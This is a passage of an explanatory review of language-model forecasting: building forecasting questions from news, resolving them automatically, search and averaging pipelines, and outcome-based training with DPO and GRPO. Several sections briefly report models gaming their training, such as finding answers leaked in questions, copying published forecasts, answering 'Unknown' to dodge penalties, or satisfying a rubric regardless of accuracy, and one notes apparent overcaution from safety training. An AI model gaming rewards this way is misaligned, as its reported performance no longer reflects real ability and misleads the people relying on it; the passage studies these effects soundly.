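5. It then removed wording that gave away the answer. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer somewhere in their own text, although the instructions to DeepSeek had forbidden this. Llama replaced the revealing words with general ones, and a text search discarded any question that still contained its answer. This left 150,500.
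6. A filter on the type of answer removed questions with numeric answers, leaving 62,279.
7. They kept only questions that resolved after 1 January 2024, for a final set of 52,183.

The sixth step removed more than half of the remaining questions, so the set contains no questions about inflation rates, vote shares or casualty figures. About 45% of the answers are people's names, and another 20% are places.

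As a check, Chandak and colleagues gave another model each question along with its source article, and the model answered 95% correctly. This shows that the articles contain the answers, but not that anyone could reasonably have forecast them.

The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents a question. The method is also easy to rerun when newer models make old questions useless. *AlphaBet* (2026) applied it to later news from a partly different group of outlets and produced a set of the same size, with questions that resolved between August 2025 and February 2026.

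To find out whether the filters were worth the trouble, Chandak and colleagues trained copies of the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on three versions of the data:

- 30,000 questions with no filtering made the model worse at forecasting than before training.
- 30,000 questions with only the revealing words removed made it better.
- 10,000 questions that had passed every filter gave higher accuracy and a better Brier score than the 30,000 partly filtered ones, with a third of the training.

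The first result probably arose because the model learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. The third result is less certain. All 10,000 questions came from Forbes, so the choice of outlet may have contributed, and the team made its design decisions on a validation set of only 207 questions. Still, removing leaked answers turned a harmful dataset into a useful one, which adding more unfiltered questions would not have done.

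### What the news leaves out

News reports mostly cover things that happened, so a yes/no question written from an article is likely to have the answer Yes. It may also include details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Asking for a name avoids the bias towards Yes, but a forecaster can still infer from the Ukrainian question that parliament is about to confirm somebody.

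One remedy is to write the question without knowing the answer. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses an earlier procedure that builds questions only from what was known before a chosen date. About 27% of its 8,041 yes/no questions resolved Yes. Bosse and colleagues instead used questions about events that had not yet happened. In the autumn of 2025, they gave models with web search 2,500 starting texts, mostly news articles, and the models drafted 14,073 questions about events before the end of the year. Other models checked each draft for difficulty, ambiguity and whether software could later find the answer. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, of which 29% resolved Yes, close to the rate on Metaculus.

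Professional forecasters reviewed a sample of these questions and would have accepted 75% of them. They considered 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% too flawed to resolve properly. Writing the questions in advance also did not remove every pattern in the answers. For questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always No. A model could do well on such questions by learning that large institutions are slow to carry out their plans.

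When questions are written from news articles, the mix of topics depends on the outlet. For *FutureSim*, a test that replays past news day by day, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and kept the best 330. Of these, 28% concerned international politics, 24% war, 23% sports and only 6% US politics. The questions cover world affairs more broadly than Polymarket's do, but most have no human forecast to compare with.

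### Settling the answers automatically

For template questions, a program looks up the data series' value for the chosen date. This takes little effort and is reliable, although the publisher may later revise the figure. ForecastBench uses the latest version. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and others can dispute it before it becomes final. Jia and colleagues found disputes in fewer than 1% of settled markets, but an undisputed answer can still be wrong.

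OpenForesight takes its answers from the articles, so a grader only has to decide whether a model's answer means the same thing. For example, "Geoffrey Hinton" should match "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". Chandak and colleagues used one language model to grade answers during training and another for the final tests. The two models' grades matched on about 97% of answers in a sample, and they matched human judgments more than 95% of the time.

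Questions written before the event are harder to resolve because someone has to find out what happened. Bosse and colleagues found that a person checking carefully, even with AI assistance, needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. They instead had three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro search the web for the answers, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed.

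An expert then independently resolved 100 of the questions and found four errors. Two answers were the wrong way round, and two questions should have been annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, but with a sample this small it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimated share of questions that needed annulling is about 4%, half of Metaculus's rate, though the uncertainty range of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus figure.

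The agents had most trouble confirming that something had not happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, it would have been widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence for No. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering that requires searching a database, and most current agents struggle with web forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDF files. The Gemini agents found no reports of new names and got the answer wrong.

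Another question depended on what a government web page had shown before the end of 2025. Gemini resolved the question from the current page because its "last updated" date fell in the right period. Opus, under one version of its instructions, found archived copies of the page from that period.

Voting among agents does little to correct mistakes they share. Gemini 3 Pro, which was used to resolve these questions, also had the best Brier score forecasting them, 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If it misreads evidence the same way when forecasting and resolving, some of its wrong forecasts would count as correct. This probably explains little of its lead, since only about 2% of the answers were reversed, but using a different model to resolve the questions would remove the doubt.

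### Late reports and closed archives

A question written from an article also needs a correct resolution date, which can be hard to determine because newspapers often report events late or mention old ones in passing. If an event took place in March but the question used the article's June publication date, a forecaster given news up to May could read the answer. OpenForesight uses the earlier of the date DeepSeek proposed and the article's publication date. As a further precaution, Chandak and colleagues show their model only news from at least a month before that date.

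That margin is often too small. For their test questions, they had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each answer was available. Only about 70% of the original dates were within a month of that date. They removed questions that had resolved too early and checked the rest by hand, which helped reduce 1,000 draft questions to 302. The test set cost $800, or more than $2.60 per question. They did not run these checks on the training set because of the cost, so some training questions probably come with articles that reveal the answer.

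An example from Goel and colleagues shows how hard it can be to find the true date. One draft question asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The organisation had already named Mexico in January. GPT-5.5, using web search, put the date at 11 November 2025, because Canada had just lost its measles-free status and only the United States and Mexico were close to the same threshold. Goel and colleagues discarded the question. But working out in November that Mexico would be next seems a lot like forecasting, so the rule that excluded this question may also remove others that reward good reasoning.

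Article dates are unreliable. *The Corroboration Illusion* used Common Crawl News data containing 17.4 million articles from 10,600 publishers, and the pages' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. The study instead used the time when the archive copied each page, since a copy can't contain anything written later.

Reuters and the Associated Press have stopped letting even Common Crawl copy their pages, in response to AI companies' commercial use of news for training. By 2025 many other established outlets had done the same. As a result, Chandak and colleagues took 44% of their training articles from Forbes and 32% from the Hindustan Times. The missing sources affect the choice of topics and also make false resolution dates harder to catch, because news agencies are often the first to report an event, and an archive without them is more likely to contain only later accounts.

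## How a forecasting system turns a question into a probability

Most current forecasting systems broadly follow a pattern that Halawi and colleagues set in early 2024. They break a question into smaller questions, search for news, discard irrelevant results and reason from the rest to a probability. They repeat the process several times, combine the answers and sometimes adjust the final number with a formula.

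### The 2024 template

In a first test, 14 language models made forecasts without any news. Most had Brier scores of around 0.25 or worse, no better than always forecasting 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the crowd forecast.

A language model wrote news search queries, some directly from the question and some from sub-questions, and the system sent them to two news services. For an election, a direct query finds polls, while queries from sub-questions also find articles on campaign finances and the economy. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, then rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and summarised the articles that passed. GPT-4 received the 15 most relevant summaries. Its instructions were to restate the question, argue for both answers, weigh the arguments, make an initial forecast, and then check that forecast for overconfidence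 and compare it with base rates.

The team also fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4 (trained it further on chosen examples) to reason well without these instructions. They generated 73,632 forecasts with reasoning on older questions and looked for ones that had beaten the crowd. Selecting on that basis alone would have taught the model to be overconfident, because a forecast of 99% scores better than one of 80% whenever the event happens, even if 80% was more justified. They therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, which left 13,253, and trained the model to give the average of its own forecast and the crowd's. If the model had said 70% and the crowd 60%, the target was 65%. Their budget limited training to the 6,000 most recent examples.

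The final forecast combined three answers from the ordinary GPT-4 and three from the fine-tuned copy, using an average that limits the influence of outliers. The results on 914 test questions were:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the best instructions, no news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| With news added | 0.186 |
| With news and fine-tuning (full system) | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
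| Crowd and full system combined, crowd weighted four to one | 0.146 |

The full system closed about half the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd, and most of the improvement came from giving the model news articles. It did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure. On early forecasts with at least five relevant articles and a crowd forecast between 30% and 70%, it scored 0.240 against the crowd's 0.247, but these were only 22% of all forecasts. On the others it hedged, rarely giving very low probabilities even when the evidence was decisive. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had made the model too cautious.

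### Searching for evidence

The 2024 system chose all its queries before reading anything. Newer systems often use agentic search, in which the model reads the results of one query before choosing the next. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, gives an example from a backtest. The question was whether the geography website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January. Murphy's system made five independent attempts, and the second went as follows:

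| Step | Finding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 50% |
| 1 | Attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time | 5% |
| 2 | Trump has signed the order and Google Maps has changed its label | 65% |
| 3–8 | Further searches are inconclusive | 65% |
| 9 | WorldAtlas uses fixed map images | 65% |
| 10 | Sites with fixed maps take one to three years to update | 28% |

The question resolved No. The base rate in the first step was a poor guide because few attempts to rename a place have the support of a presidential order and Google. The agent found the decisive fact about the maps only in the ninth step, after it had learned enough to ask how the site made them.

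Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured in *AIA Forecaster* how much this kind of search helps. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, scored 0.1230 on ForecastBench questions without search, 0.1174 with queries fixed in advance and 0.1140 with agentic search (lower is better). With a worse search service, fixed queries scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search. This may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search.

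The benefit of search also depends on the question. On questions from forecasting platforms, removing search from Murphy's system worsened its Brier score from about 0.05 to 0.10. On questions about data series, removing it made no clear difference, because the agent could still fetch the data with other tools. In a live test on 64 prediction markets in August 2025, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, much better than the system did without search, probably because the model made confident forecasts from old information.

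Paying for a particular search service seems to matter less, since Metaculus (2026) compared several over three tournament seasons and found none with a consistent advantage. Misreading the search results is a more basic problem. Bot makers told Metaculus that their programs sometimes mistook an open question for a resolved one and submitted a near-certain forecast.

### From evidence to a probability

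After each search, Murphy's agent must rewrite a short set of notes containing its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It must also explain any change in the probability. The notes are meant to keep important facts from getting lost as search results accumulate.

Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. When the agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, removing the notes lowered the index by 3.0 points and removing search lowered it by 4.6. The notes helped less with a cheaper Gemini model and not at all with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so they may make up for a weakness that only some models have.

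In this method, the model sets how far each piece of evidence moves the probability. Murphy also tried calculating the change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. A model rated each search result from 0 to 10 on how typical it would be if the answer were Yes, then on how typical it would be if the answer were No. The program then multiplied the odds of Yes by roughly the ratio of the first rating to the second, so ratings of 8 and 4 would nearly double the odds.

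On 80 questions, given the same evidence, the best version of this calculation scored 65.7 on the index and the model's own judgment scored 70.4. One difficulty is that search results overlap, and simple multiplication counts ten articles about one announcement as ten separate pieces of evidence. The best version corrected for this only roughly, by reducing the effect of each result to about a third (on the log-odds scale introduced below).

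### Repeating and reconciling

The five attempts at the WorldAtlas question gave an average forecast of 57%. Only the second identified the fixed maps as important. Its forecast of 28% had a better Brier score than the average forecast (0.08 against 0.32), but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt to trust.

Averaging is safer because the Brier score penalises large errors heavily. If one attempt gives 0% and another gives 100%, their scores average 0.5 whatever happens, while their average of 50% scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, averaging ten forecasts from Alur and colleagues' system lowered the score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140. In a separate test on market questions, most of the gain came from the first five forecasts.

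A language model can also reconcile the forecasts, but two methods that Alur and colleagues tried did worse than the plain average. A model that read all ten forecasts and wrote a final answer gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, and one that chose the best of the ten scored 0.1191. They scored 0.1125, slightly better than the average, with a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements, such as conflicting base rates, and runs new searches to settle them. For the WorldAtlas question, a supervisor could have checked how often the site redraws its maps. The supervisor's answer replaces the average only when it reports high confidence. Murphy, however, found that a similar step did worse than averaging.

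Combining forecasts from different models can add information as well as reduce noise. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tested 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench questions, using weights learned from separate questions. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's strongest model. With so many pairs tested, this shows that good pairs exist, but not that most pairs are good. Adding more models did not reliably help. The strongest models often make similar errors, so adding a weaker model with different errors can help more than adding another strong one.

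But combining a strong forecaster with a weak one can also make the forecast less accurate than the strong one's alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models and people ranked new business ventures by their prospects before the outcomes were known. Every large combination did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The company Cassi, whose system led ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard in July 2026, uses several models and a step that reconciles their forecasts. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) described the system in January 2026. It wrote sub-questions and search queries, then filtered the results for relevance and recency. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 made forecasts, and another model read their reasoning and produced a final answer. If that answer was far from the market price, a model reviewed it and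 could change it. This last step improved the Brier score by almost 0.01. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi had refined how the system gathered and combined information but kept the same overall design.

Such a long pipeline may not be necessary. In January, Cassi tied with a simpler entry from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which gave search tools to a preview of its Grok 4.20 model and averaged eight forecasts. The two entries used different models, so the tie doesn't show that Cassi's extra steps were useless.

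### Sharpening the final number

Some systems finish by moving the forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. The usual method works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies them by a constant *α*:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *α* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

For a forecast of 0.70, the odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and the log-odds are 0.847. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives 1.271, which corresponds to odds of 3.56 and a probability of 3.56/4.56, or about 0.78. A forecast of 0.50 does not change. Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, uses the same formula but can also add a constant that shifts all forecasts towards Yes or No.

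Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.78 improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.49 to 0.61 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events given 70% happen more than about 74% of the time. Sharpening forecasts that were already calibrated makes them worse.

An average of forecasts is likely to be underconfident. The Good Judgment Project sharpened its crowd forecasts, moving them further from 50%, because its volunteers had different evidence. Averaging also pulls extreme forecasts towards 50%, because someone who should say 99% can err much further down than up. But ten runs of one model that read the same articles have little separate evidence to combine, so their agreement is a weaker reason to sharpen. Sharpening also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%. It would have moved the WorldAtlas average from 57% to 60% on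 a question whose answer was No.

Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged, so sharpening the forecasts helped. With *α* = √3, a value taken from earlier theoretical work, the plain average's score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They report the same score for the complete system, which includes the supervisor, so it is unclear whether the supervisor still helps once the forecasts are sharpened. When they instead learned the adjustment from Halawi and colleagues' older questions, the score was 0.1104.

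Metaculus similarly found that Platt scaling would have improved the average Brier score of bots in two of its tournaments by 0.016 on yes/no questions. But Halawi and colleagues gained nothing from recalibration, Murphy found no clear gain, and Cassi doesn't use it because its forecasts are already well calibrated. One developer in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* abandoned a related adjustment for multiple-choice questions after it took too much probability away from the correct answers. Developers can use resolved questions to check whether their forecasts are underconfident, but the right adjustment may change with the model.

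### Combining a model with a market

On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' complete system scored 0.1076 and the median superforecaster scored 0.1110, where lower is better. The difference is too small to show which was more accurate, and the system's result came from a backtest. Alur and colleagues also built a harder test from 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. On that test, the market price was more accurate, scoring 0.1106 against the system's 0.1258. In the live test of 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

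The system was still useful on the harder test. A weighted average of its forecast (about one-third) and the market price (about two-thirds) scored 0.106, better than either alone.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) explains when a less accurate model can improve an existing forecast. Suppose a market's forecast for an interest rate cut is 70% and a model's forecast is 55%. If the event happened 66% of the time in similar past cases, the market was 4 points too high and the model was 11 points too low. The best combined forecast therefore moves 4 of the 15 points from the market towards the model, which gives the model a weight of about 27%.

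In general, let *g* be the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome. The best weight on the model is

*λ* = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²],

where E means the average over many questions. The weight is zero if the model's disagreements have no relation to the existing forecast's errors, however large those disagreements are.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with four open-weight models that had no access to news. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757. Combining the models with those forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved the score to 0.0732. The models' total weight averaged 20% in the quarter of questions with the fewest traders or forecasters, and 3% in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket the gain was close to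 zero. Alur and colleagues' larger gain on active markets may be due to their system's access to news. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar average gain on 1,173 later questions, but it was too uncertain to confirm the result.

They also found that showing a model the existing forecast roughly halved what the model could add to it, presumably because the model moved its own forecast towards the existing one. Cassi's system partly avoids this by making its own forecast before it looks at the market price.

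### What bot makers report

Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots and surveys their developers. It received 39 replies after the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of them from prize winners, and then analysed 42 bots from spring 2026. The table shows how strongly some practices correlated with tournament scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
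|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Spending more time on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The results changed a lot between surveys. In autumn, 86% of winners combined several forecasts, but in spring, bots that did so had slightly lower scores on average (−0.19). Bots that sharpened their forecasts also tended to score lower in spring (−0.30), while those that checked similar questions or markets (0.34), extracted text from web pages (0.33) or researched sub-questions (0.24) tended to score higher. None of the 33 features in the spring analysis was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing so many. These are also only correlations, and a developer who writes code to read web pages may be more careful in other ways too.

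The evidence that scaffolds matter is somewhat stronger, because Metaculus enters its own bots with one simple prompt for comparison. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat their simple counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The best simple bot came 2nd in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026. Better scaffolds may explain only part of this decline. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the best simple bot that spring used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best bots in the survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

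## How models are trained on the outcomes of events

Most of the systems described so far run on general-purpose models, and their developers improve the searching and averaging around those models. Researchers can also train the model itself to forecast, using events that resolved after its knowledge cutoff. The model reads news from before the event and gives a probability. A program scores the forecast against the outcome, so nobody has to write example answers or grade the reasoning. The training algorithm then makes responses that scored well more likely.

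### What one outcome can teach

A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecast of 70% comes from weighing the evidence well, and another of 95% comes from misreading an article. The 95% forecast gets the better Brier score if the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Training on yes/no questions therefore often reinforces poor reasoning.

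This luck averages out over many questions, but the averaging may take a lot of data. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of the noise using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained three copies of a small model:

- The first copy earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer.
- For the second, Levy treated the answer as a probability and drew a random outcome from it. If the answer was 30, the target was 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise.
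- The third earned reward only for using the right format.

After 512 examples, the first copy solved about 75% of the problems, the second averaged 65% over several runs, and the third solved about 67.5%. Training on random outcomes was therefore slightly worse than not training on the answers.

The models Levy trained on the outcomes of real questions ended up answering 50% to everything. Training on Polymarket prices worked better, because a price of 70% contains more information than a bare Yes. But in a later essay, *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* (2026), Levy reports that models trained on the prices of busy markets did poorly on other kinds of question. Levy suspects that they had learned to find forecasts online, which fails when nobody has published one. The thesis also used a flawed version of the training algorithm, which Levy regrets, so its experiments probably exaggerate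 the difficulty of learning from outcomes.

Another option is to grade the reasoning directly. *FutureWorld* (2026), which describes a training environment built on live questions, mentions a system from UniPat AI that scores the model's process against a rubric. This reduces the role of luck, but the model learns to satisfy the rubric whether or not that improves its forecasts.

### Ranking a model's own forecasts

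In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained a model on rankings of its own forecasts. According to their summary, they collected 12,100 Polymarket questions and had the model produce several lines of reasoning for each, all ending in a forecast. They ranked these by how close the forecast was to the outcome, then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked of two responses more likely and the lower-ranked one less likely.

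Accuracy rose by between 7% and 10%, making two models with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as accurate as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

DPO can encourage overconfidence because a ranking shows which forecast was closer to the outcome but not by how much. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 90% ranks above one of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, even though its expected Brier score is worse. Halawi and colleagues had tried to limit such overconfidence by discarding forecasts far from the crowd's.

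### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Reinforcement learning can use the size of the score as well as the ranking. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, tried several algorithms, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek had introduced for maths problems. For forecasting, GRPO works as follows:

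1. The model receives a question with news from before the forecast date and writes a group of separate responses, each ending in a probability.
2. The program gives each response a reward, here the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes every word of a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of one with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

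The table shows a group of four forecasts for one question.

| Forecast | Reward if Yes | Advantage if Yes | Reward if No | Advantage if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.085 | −0.36 | +0.215 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.015 | −0.49 | +0.085 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.035 | −0.64 | −0.065 |
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.065 | −0.81 | −0.235 |

The algorithm reinforces the 90% forecast most if the answer is Yes, but penalises it by more than three times that amount if the answer is No. If the true chance of Yes is 70%, the advantages averaged over many such questions are +0.005 for a forecast of 60%, +0.015 for 70%, +0.005 for 80% and −0.025 for 90%, so training favours the correct probability.

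The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, which makes training more stable. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.057 if the answer is Yes and 0.168 if it is No, so the division makes the advantages after a No about three times smaller relative to those after a Yes. This weakens the heavy penalty after a No, which had discouraged overconfidence. The average advantages become −0.66 for 60%, −0.03 for 70%, +0.32 for 80% and +0.38 for 90%, so training now favours 90%.

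In general, if *q* is the true probability of Yes, and *σ*<sub>Yes</sub> and *σ*<sub>No</sub> are the two standard deviations, the division makes the algorithm behave as if the probability were

(*q*/*σ*<sub>Yes</sub>) / (*q*/*σ*<sub>Yes</sub> + (1 − *q*)/*σ*<sub>No</sub>).

In this example, that is 87% instead of 70%. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that the division can cause overconfidence on yes/no questions, and *AlphaBet* extends the analysis to any number of outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another.

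Experiments support this analysis. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO and no added safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The overconfident model gave a probability of zero to President Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with President Macron. In *AlphaBet*'s tests, the division worsened the Brier and logarithmic scores but barely changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was correct.

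Large groups can also cause trouble. Levy warns in an essay that a large group of responses from a small model will usually include forecasts of both 0% and 100%, so one of these gets the best reward whatever happens. Turtel and colleagues used groups of four responses per question.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek on 10,000 Polymarket questions, then added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated. Without the division, some responses drifted into a mixture of Chinese and English or into gibberish, so they added penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations. Their other main algorithm, ReMax, subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. The results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions were:

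| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 8.9% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 5.4% |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 6.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3% |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 4.3% |

After training, the small model was more accurate than o1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, although part of the ReMax model's lead came from combining seven forecasts. The market was still far more accurate, but in a simulation that bought one share per question, the ReMax model made $52 on $433 of bets, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%, so the model may have had information that those prices didn't reflect.

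### Rewarding free-text answers

Chandak and colleagues reduced the role of luck by asking for names and places, which are harder to guess than yes/no answers. Their model, OpenForecaster-8B, gives one answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is correct. They adapted the Brier score to this format:

- 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is right
- −*q*² if it is wrong.

If the answer has a chance *c* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected score is 2*cq* − *q*². This reaches its maximum of *c*² when *q* = *c*, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly.

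But *c*² is tiny for hard questions. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is at most 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. If the model is overconfident and reports a confidence above 20%, guessing has a negative expected score. The model therefore learns to stop guessing, and the algorithm can't reinforce correct answers that the model never tries.

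Chandak and colleagues solved this by adding one point for a correct answer. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, the highest expected reward rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence *q*, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. When they trained on the adapted Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. With the extra point, this fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its Brier score was negative, which is worse than stating zero confidence every time.

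Chandak and colleagues built their final model from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on OpenForesight, about 52,000 questions they had written from news articles, and on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Each question came with up to five extracts from older articles. They used GRPO with eight responses per question and did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

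The training data included both free-text and yes/no questions because neither type was enough alone. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 free-text questions raised the adapted Brier score on free-text questions from −0.009 to 0.086 and accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%, but did not improve forecasts on Metaculus yes/no questions. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold raised the free-text score only to 0.004, while an equal mixture of both types raised it to 0.065. The comparison is somewhat unfair to yes/no questions because the Manifold set went back five years, and many of the answers may have been in the model's earlier training data.

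Chandak and colleagues then tested OpenForecaster on 302 free-text questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets they had not used for training. It had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but somewhat less accurate than other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, a separate benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of the models tested. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it beat DeepSeek-R1 but was well behind GPT-OSS-120B. All the models received the same kind of news extracts, so these results measure how well they use evidence, not how well they search for it.

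The training also made answers to related long-range questions more consistent overall. Average arbitrage profit, a measure of inconsistency, fell across ten checks by 15% in the detailed results (44% in the main text). However, answers about events and their opposites became less consistent.

Calibration improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which test reasoning in academic subjects. This suggests that the model learned something general about how much confidence to express. A developer could use the better-calibrated confidence levels to reduce false statements, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a confidence below 10%. But an overconfident model can improve its calibration just by lowering all its confidence levels, so the result doesn't show that the model became better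 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How one training event gives away another

In ordinary machine learning, the order of the training examples matters little. In forecasting, the outcome of one event can reveal the answer to a question about another. Suppose a training set contains these two questions:

- Question A, with a forecast date of 1 July, asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister on 17 July.
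- Question B, with a forecast date of 10 July, asks which prime minister will present Ukraine's budget in September.

If the model trains on A first, it learns who took office on 17 July and can use this on B, which it should forecast using only information available on 10 July. If it trains on B first, it learns the answer to A. This happens because each question resolves after the other's forecast date. Sorting by date helps only when one question resolves before the forecast date of the next, and thousands of questions written from the same months of news will often overlap.

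A model that can recall answers gets high rewards without weighing evidence, so it learns less about forecasting. Repeating the data makes this worse. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained on each question once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model "learns the future". However, Chandak and colleagues noticed no difference between sorting by resolution date and shuffling, and their final run went through the data five times. Their comparison doesn't show that this leakage is harmless, because sorting by resolution date still leaves overlaps like the one between A and B.

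Overlap between training and test questions is more serious because it can inflate the reported results. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided it by testing only on questions whose forecast dates came after the last training question had resolved. Even with this precaution, training can improve forecasts by supplying recent facts, even if the model's reasoning gets no better. For example, training on events up to April gives a model information that helps it forecast events in May.

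### Larger models

By 2026, researchers had applied outcome training to models with 32 billion to more than 100 billion parameters. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated yes/no questions. It used GRPO with four responses per question and the logarithmic score as the reward, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 22% to 10%. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger, scored 0.211 without this training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B improved its score only to 0.239, so repeated sampling can't explain most of the gain.

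The untrained model was a weak starting point, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Some leakage is also possible. The last forecast date in the training questions was 30 January 2025 and the first in the test questions was 1 February, but questions could take several weeks to resolve, so some training outcomes may be later than the first test forecasts.

The forecasting company Mantic reports similar success with GPT-OSS-120B in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines. Mantic had research agents gather evidence for about 10,000 questions, then trained the model to turn this evidence into probabilities. Mantic chose the Brier score as the reward because it made training more stable than the logarithmic score did, perhaps by avoiding very large penalties.

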